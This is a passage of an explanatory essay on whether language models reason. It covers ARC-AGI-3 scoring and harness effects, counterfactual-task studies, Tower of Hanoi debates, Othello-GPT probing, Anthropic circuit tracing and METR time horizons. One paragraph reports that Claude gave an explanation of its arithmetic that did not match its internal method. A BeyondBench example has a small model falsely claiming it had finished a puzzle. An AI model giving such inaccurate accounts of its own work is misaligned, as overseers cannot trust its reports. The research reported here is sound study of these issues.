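Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers used it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

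The score for a level depends on how many actions it took:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed, and a is the number the model used. Beating the human earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the human on each level scores 25%. The total is therefore not the percentage of games solved, and it should not be compared directly with the statement that humans solve 100%. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

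Even so, models did very badly at first. The best score in the foundation's April paper was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished only the first level of each game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models must have failed most of the first levels or wasted many actions on them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the March launch, when models were compared with the second-best of the ten human players. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

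### Which of Astra's two scores measures the model

Some of the early failure was due to how ARC Prize ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored just 7.8%. Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, leaving Sol with only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

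OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on one set of 55 hidden games at different levels of reasoning effort, including these:

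| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a tester who finished.

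ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. A team at Duke University wrote one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness can also contain most of the solution. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

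The Standard harness avoids this and treats every company's model alike. It also requires the model to select what to keep in its notes. Outsiders can read these notes, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions.

But the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games. It preserves Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, just as every human tester could remember their own. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't learn. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their reasoning preserved and offers them to customers that way.

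The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. Both points are correct, but the headline overstates the harness's role. With the same two kinds of help, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in July, while Astra scored almost 100% on harder ones, so most of that difference must come from the model.

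The Standard score is therefore better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score better measures what Astra can do. On the Standard harness, Astra surprisingly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which may have a similar explanation. A model that cannot reason privately may reason more in its visible notes, which this harness keeps.

### How Astra learned the games

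In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize regards such notes as small world models that Astra built while playing. In a separate test with a more elaborate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route planner, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't compare their results with Astra's results from this test.

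With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even after models learned to win, they would need much more exploration than people. Astra also learned much faster than DeepMind's MuZero, which needed 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game to set its record.

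This doesn't prove that Astra is as efficient as a person by Chollet's 2019 definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, while his formula also accounts for what the player already knew. Adults have years of experience when they start a new game, but Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and with RL on tasks that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. ARC Prize showed an early version of the games in summer 2025, so developers had time to create similar ones for training. Such training would have been harder than practising for the earlier puzzles, since the hidden games differ from the public ones, but outsiders can't rule out that it happened.

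### What ARC Prize and Chollet conclude

The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It also points out that the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world. Greg Kamradt, its president, is more enthusiastic about the result itself, which he describes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The two statements are compatible, because a person can also match others at a set of games without matching them at everything.

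Chollet's own position has been harder to reconcile with events. On Patel's podcast in 2024, he called language models a dead end for AGI and said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that by spring 2026 he was saying any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. Language models made that improvement within months.

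The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which names Chollet as the benchmark's designer, offers a way to connect the two positions by separating "base LLMs" from reasoning models. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "base" means a model answers without extended reasoning, even if it has had post-training. The paper argues that base models can only recall and blend patterns from their training, and reports that the latest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It says reasoning models can adapt to new tasks to some degree, but only in areas where they have enough knowledge and where answers could be checked during training.

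Astra's success is consistent with that last claim, because a program can also check the result of a game. But it makes "dead end" look wrong. The company that Chollet had accused of delaying progress gave language models the reasoning he considers essential. His earlier criticism is stronger as an argument against the idea that larger models alone would be enough. The poor results without reasoning are also evidence against the strongest version of the core claim, that predicting text already supplies the whole ability.

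ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Case and Danger call a test of innovation ARC-AGI-4, but ARC Prize does not appear to have published one yet. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for language models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one, and ARC-AGI-3 for six months. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, the shrinking intervals matter more than any single score, though developers may also be putting more effort into each new version.

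### Language models in ordinary games

Commercial games last much longer than ARC's games and have richer worlds, but the web is full of guides to them. BALROG, a 2024 benchmark by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, measures how far a model gets in six game environments. The best models made about a third of the possible progress on average, and less than 2% in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Those results predate most of the reasoning models, so they are a poor measure of current ability.

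In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight language models. The models were not allowed to use a chess program, but they got three more attempts after proposing an illegal move. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. In an earlier round, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games because it failed to propose a legal move within the allowed attempts. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, put o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. That is far below AlphaZero's level, even though o3's training data must have included a great deal about chess. Newer models are probably stronger.

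Harnesses have varied widely in how much they help the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, its harness supplied data from the game's memory, a map of the explored areas and specialised helpers for planning routes. The first complete run took about 800 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images of the screen. Sol therefore had much less help, although FireRed is an old game with many published walkthroughs.

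Better evidence of learning comes from Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ends. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed Sol completing one of its randomised daily challenges. Sol cannot have memorised that challenge, though knowledge of the first Slay the Spire, which it has also beaten, would have helped. OpenAI mentions success only in the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. These are all individual runs, some streamed by enthusiasts, so they don't show how often the model fails.

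DeepMind returned to games with SIMA 2, presented in November 2025. The agent uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in three-dimensional games, seeing the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then from its own attempts, for which Gemini proposed tasks and judged the results. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and had some success in games it had not trained on. It still struggled with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of recent play. Most of its tasks, such as finding an object or building something simple, were also much smaller than winning a game. Even so, its results support Karpathy's view that the agents in Universe failed for lack of pretraining, though the human recordings helped too.

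The specialised agents of the 2010s were much stronger at their own games than language models are. No language model has shown strength close to AlphaZero's at chess through its own play, and OpenAI Five made several decisions a second, which is too fast for a model that reasons at length before each move. But each of those agents could play only the game it had trained on. Sol and Astra can start a new game without further training, and in ARC-AGI-3 Astra usually learned to win in fewer actions than a person.

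## Experiments that alter the problem or examine the network

A model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle may have been trained on similar ones, and its score does not show how it found the answer. Two kinds of controlled experiment give better evidence of how it did. Some researchers take a problem that models already solve and change a detail, so that a remembered answer is wrong but the method still works. Others read the numbers inside a network and then alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Both are mainly relevant to the core claim, because a central ability to reason should survive small changes to a problem and should leave some trace in the network.

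### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks in this way and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 9, the only digits are 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column from the right means nine instead of the ten it means in ordinary base 10.

In base 9, 45 + 37 is 83. In the right-hand column, 5 + 7 is twelve, which is one nine plus three, leaving 3 with 1 to carry. In the next column, 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Someone who ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 will write 82.

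GPT-4 got all of 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%. Wu and colleagues also checked that the models understood the instruction, by asking which number comes next after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its failure. Claude answered fewer than half correctly, so misunderstanding may explain more of its drop from 99.8% to 0.2%.

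GPT-4's scores also fell on other tasks. These are its results when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Usual score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Normal compass directions | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
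| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Draw a logical conclusion | Premises mostly true | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge the altered openings. It did much better on the altered logic problems.

Familiarity seems to matter more than similarity to the usual task. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8, more than three times its score in base 9.

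One objection is that people would also do worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse if they had to hurry, but expect that they could manage with enough time. They did not test any people. They also concede that some altered tasks may be harder in themselves. For example, a musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then take the extra step of converting it.

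GPT-4 could learn to add in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The 72 two-digit numbers in base 9 give 5,184 possible addition problems, so it cannot have copied the answers from the examples. It must have had some procedure for addition that it could adjust, but it did not reliably use that procedure when given only the instruction. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are not mutually exclusive, partly because models that did better on the usual version of a task generally also did better on the altered one.

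### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made much smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. They also made versions with extra steps, and versions with an added sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

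In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
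|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so it cannot have been recalling the answers. Most of the smaller models lost between 3 and 12 points, and Google's Gemma 7B lost 24. Mirzadeh and colleagues think contamination may be part of the reason. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that the results are not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede this under their critics' assumptions. With only 100 original problems, a model that is right 87% of the time will often score three points higher or lower by luck. Still, 21 of the 25 models did noticeably better on the originals than on the typical set of variants, and luck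 on individual questions doesn't explain this very well. The original numbers may also have been slightly easier, because the variants have more three-digit answers.

The extra conditions separate the models more clearly. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes. In the harder version, the rate also falls to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 get a 25% discount. The call then costs $6.00 + $7.50 + $10.50, or $24, and $18 after the discount. Gemma's score fell by almost half on such problems, but o1-preview did no worse on them than on the simpler ones, probably because its RL training in long reasoning let it handle the extra steps.

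Every model scored lower when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. Some of the mistakes fit this explanation. When a question gave today's prices for school supplies and mentioned that they were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. But other mistakes are partly due to confusing questions. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably think the donations matter, because people seldom mention facts for no reason, especially not in school exams. The study has no scores for people, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from confusing questions.

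The researchers also tried putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the useless fact. Llama 3 8B hardly improved, but some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a great deal. This difference is hard to explain with any simple account, including the researchers' own.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

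2ⁿ − 1

moves. The puzzle therefore gets longer without requiring any new idea, which makes it a good test of whether a model has learned a method or only some solutions.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They examined 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, using a simulator to check every move. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more disks. The other puzzles showed the same pattern at different sizes. Versions of the models without extended reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and worse on those of medium difficulty, and both versions failed on the hard ones.

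Two further results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although most were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. And when the prompt supplied the method, so that a model only had to carry it out, the model still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise, and that they had trouble with exact computation.

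The collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because small error rates compound over a long answer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model in this example applies the same method with the same accuracy throughout, but its score still drops to almost nothing. Claude's first mistake with ten disks often came around move 100, as expected with an error rate of 1%. But with 12 disks it came before move 50, so Claude did not apply one method with constant accuracy.

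### Replies to Apple's study

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus, appeared within days. Its strongest point is about a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river and no one may be left with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all the larger versions. With six or more pairs, that puzzle has no solution, so they marked models wrong for failing to solve versions that can't be solved.

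That is an embarrassing error, but it does not explain the result, because Claude failed even with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. It usually broke a rule after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming courses. If so, Claude's 100 correct moves in one puzzle and four in the other reflect its training data more than the difficulty of the puzzles.

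Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. The revised argument is that models decide to stop. When someone else tried to repeat the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This would explain unfinished lists, but not the illegal moves that were common in the middle of lists.

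Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and most of the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for reliable figures. The result is also hard to interpret, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook example that a model could reproduce from memory, and the original experiment was meant to pose problems that memory alone couldn't solve. But writing a program is also a sensible way for a person to produce the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require.

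Later tests support parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks even when they could work through it in stages, so the length of the answer was not the only obstacle. But they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. A long solution can be easy to find because, with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, as often as necessary.

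*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failed attempt at the seven-disk puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that all the disks had arrived. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six. The model may have been following the general shape of a familiar solution without keeping track of the disks.

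These scores are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is more than three years old and the newest model in Apple's puzzle study came out in February 2025. The best current evidence on altered problems is probably Google's Humanity's First Exam, on which the best models only occasionally failed one of four close variants. They may still be somewhat sensitive to small changes, but far less than GPT-4, whose score fell from 98% to 39%. GPT-6 Astra's wins in the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 also make it unlikely that today's models lose track of every task after a hundred steps.

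### A transparent bag of popcorn

Altering a problem can show that something is missing without showing what. Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with stories such as one in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Asked what that person thinks is in the bag, a child who understands false beliefs will answer "chocolate". GPT-4 does well on many such stories and matched six-year-olds on 40 that an assistant wrote specially for one study, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

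In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the test by making the bag transparent. The character can see the popcorn, so she has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she did. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no understanding of beliefs, and the result became a popular example of a model reciting an answer.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study of these mistakes in which researchers added a sentence spelling out what transparency meant for the person in the story. Many of the mistakes disappeared. The model could often infer what someone believes when told what she saw. It had more trouble connecting "transparent" with seeing, which may be harder for a system that has never looked at a bag. The failure was therefore at least partly due to a gap in the model's knowledge of the physical world. A wrong answer to an altered problem can have several causes, and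 researchers have to look inside the network to separate them.

### A network that learned the Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network small enough to study closely. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a player has to know the current colours to know which moves are legal.

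Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. It received only lists of moves, such as D3, C5, D6, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Memorization cannot explain this, because there are about 24.6 million ways to play the first ten moves alone, and a game can last 60. In another version, the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network's predictions were almost as accurate in those games.

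A network could conceivably do this with a large collection of rules about which moves tend to follow which. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a small separate classifier that they trained to read the network's internal state. When Othello-GPT has read part of a game, each of its layers holds a list h of 512 numbers. For each square, the simplest probe calculates

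softmax(W h)

where W is a set of weights that the researchers fit using games with known boards. The result is three probabilities, for black, white and empty. This probe was wrong about a fifth of the time, but one with an additional layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe made mistakes on about a quarter of the squares when the researchers applied it to a network with random weights. The information must therefore have come from training, and the probe had not simply worked out the board for itself.

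A probe can show that a network contains some information but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore intervened:

1. They gave the network part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. They chose a square and adjusted the internal numbers until the probe read a different colour there.
3. They let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
4. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

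The predictions changed to fit the new board. The network averaged 2.68 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board without the intervention, and 0.12 with it. It did equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which it could not have seen in training. Othello-GPT evidently had a representation of the board and used it to predict moves. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network trained to predict sequences can only learn which items tend to occur together.

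Neel Nanda found in 2023 that the representation was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, the simplest type of probe can recover the board state almost perfectly.

A 2024 LessWrong post, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", described many of Othello-GPT's internal units as following separate local rules. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, a particular disc has changed colour. A programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned a great many special cases that together nearly always give the right board.

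### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a network that predicts well has found the principle behind what it predicts. Their example came from the history of physics. Johannes Kepler could describe the paths of the planets accurately in the early 1600s, but Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

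Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits in many simulated solar systems until it could predict a planet's next position almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on the new task of predicting the force on a planet. If what the network had learned about orbits was organised around Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to get the forces right everywhere.

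The network did not get the forces right. The researchers used a program to search for short formulas that fit its answers, but the results made no physical sense. One contained a sine inside another sine. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems, although gravity was the same in all of them. The researchers gave some of the leading language models of 2025 a similar task, with examples of the forces in the prompt. These models did not recover the law of gravity either, though they could no doubt have stated it if asked.

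This is compatible with the Othello result, though it looks like the opposite. Predicting legal moves in Othello requires the colours of the discs, so training pushes Othello-GPT to represent them. The orbit network can make its predictions without the force or Newton's law, because a planet's path around its star is very nearly an ellipse. A network that identifies the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict the next position, as Kepler could. Training a network to predict text or orbits teaches it what those predictions require.

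The two experiments also measure different things. A probe can find any information in the network's internal numbers, however the network arranges it. Fine-tuning on a few examples shows which information the network relies on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello, fine-tuning networks to state the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but they usually allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. A network can therefore represent the board, as Li and colleagues showed, and still generalise mainly according to which moves are legal next.

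In an earlier study of Manhattan taxi journeys, Vafa and other colleagues found a similar weakness with more practical consequences. Their network gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist. This flawed map was good enough for familiar routes, but the network's success rate fell sharply when the researchers forced it to make detours.

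The orbit experiment is weaker evidence about large language models than about prediction in general. Its network was tiny compared with a language model and was trained only on orbits. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, which state the law that people have already found. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence than any orbit network on the separate question of whether a language model can find a law that nobody has written down.

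### Looking inside a language model

Researchers have since applied both methods to real language models. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at some of its answers. They built a version of the model with parts of the network replaced by units that are easier to interpret, tracked how these units influenced one another, and checked the result by changing units in the original model.

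In one example, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found some direct influence of that kind, but they also found units representing Texas, which became active after "Dallas" and contributed to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed these units and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore taken an intermediate step that was not in the text. Keller and Eisenmann cite such work as evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning.

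In another example, Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other determined that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from its own way of adding, so what a model writes about its reasoning is poor evidence of how it reasons.

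This method of adding may explain GPT-4's trouble with base 9, although GPT-4 is a different model and may add differently. A remembered table of last digits works for every pair of numbers in base 10. In base 9 the table is wrong whenever there is a carry. For example, 5 + 7 ends in 3 instead of 2. A model that adds this way has learned something much more general than a list of sums, but it hasn't learned a form of addition that applies to every base. Its knowledge is also general in another way, because some of the same units were active when the model had to work out the year of a journal article from its volume number, a task in which no plus sign appeared.

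Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. The replacement network only approximates the original, so it can miss part of what the original does. They also examined individual answers, and an explanation of one sum doesn't show how the model handles all sums.

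### How much is left of the memorisation hypothesis

The claim that language models only recombine text is too vague to test as a whole, but these experiments test more specific versions of it. One version, that models store answers and retrieve them, is false as a general account. GPT-4o solved school problems equally well when the numbers were changed, GPT-4 could add in base 9 after 16 examples, and Othello-GPT made legal moves in games it could not have seen. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, but counts the idea that they do nothing else as one of the six misconceptions.

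Lin also points out that copying need not be word for word, since a model can copy the structure of an argument or a method. In this version of the hypothesis, models learn procedures, but these are tied to the conditions in which they usually appear, such as base 10, lists that count from 0 and exam questions without irrelevant facts. Most results from 2023 to 2025 fit this version well, and much better than they fit word-for-word copying. It also explains why more training, longer reasoning and a few examples in the prompt all helped, since each gives a model more procedures or a better chance of finding the right one.

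Someone who holds the core claim can accept this. General intelligence may be no more than a large enough collection of partial methods, with some ability to combine and correct them. People's knowledge is patchy too. Experiments in 1980 found that many university students expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube, though the same students could presumably catch a ball. Almost nobody derives Newton's law from watching the planets, so a network that fails to do so may be no worse than an ordinary observer.

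A sceptic can reply that people who notice that their usual method has stopped working can often work out another from first principles, as a patient adult can with arithmetic in base 9. On this view, that ability is central, and learning more specialised methods does not supply it. GPT-4 mostly lacked it. Astra's success in games without instructions suggests that recent models have a good deal of it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra was trained on, and nobody has shown what happens inside the model when it revises its guess about a rule.

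The existing experiments cannot settle this, because they have mostly examined either the behaviour of large models or the inner workings of small ones. A better experiment would take a capable model with public training data, teach it a rule that does not appear in those data, and trace whether it adapts a circuit it already has or builds a separate one. For example, a single addition circuit that worked in every number base would be evidence of a general method, while a new circuit for each base would be evidence of a larger collection of separate methods, even if all the answers were right.

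## Observation of models at work

Most tests use short problems with known answers. A worker may have to spend days on a problem that a colleague has described badly, and then judge whether the result is good enough. Researchers have therefore measured the length of the tasks that models can finish, whether a client would accept their work, and how much of a laboratory's own research they can do. These observations come closer than exam scores to measuring what people usually mean by AGI. They are also harder to interpret, because people help the models and choose their tasks, and many of the figures come from the companies that sell the models.

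### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

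1. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate and read off the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = σ(β log₂(h / t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

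The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a higher success rate requires much shorter tasks. An employer who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can give it tasks only about a tenth as long as those it completes 50% of the time. For this reason, Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar.

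A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. That rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

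### From minutes to a working week

The first five figures in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
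| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on a revised set of tasks, and Faisal reports 3.6 months in the latest update.

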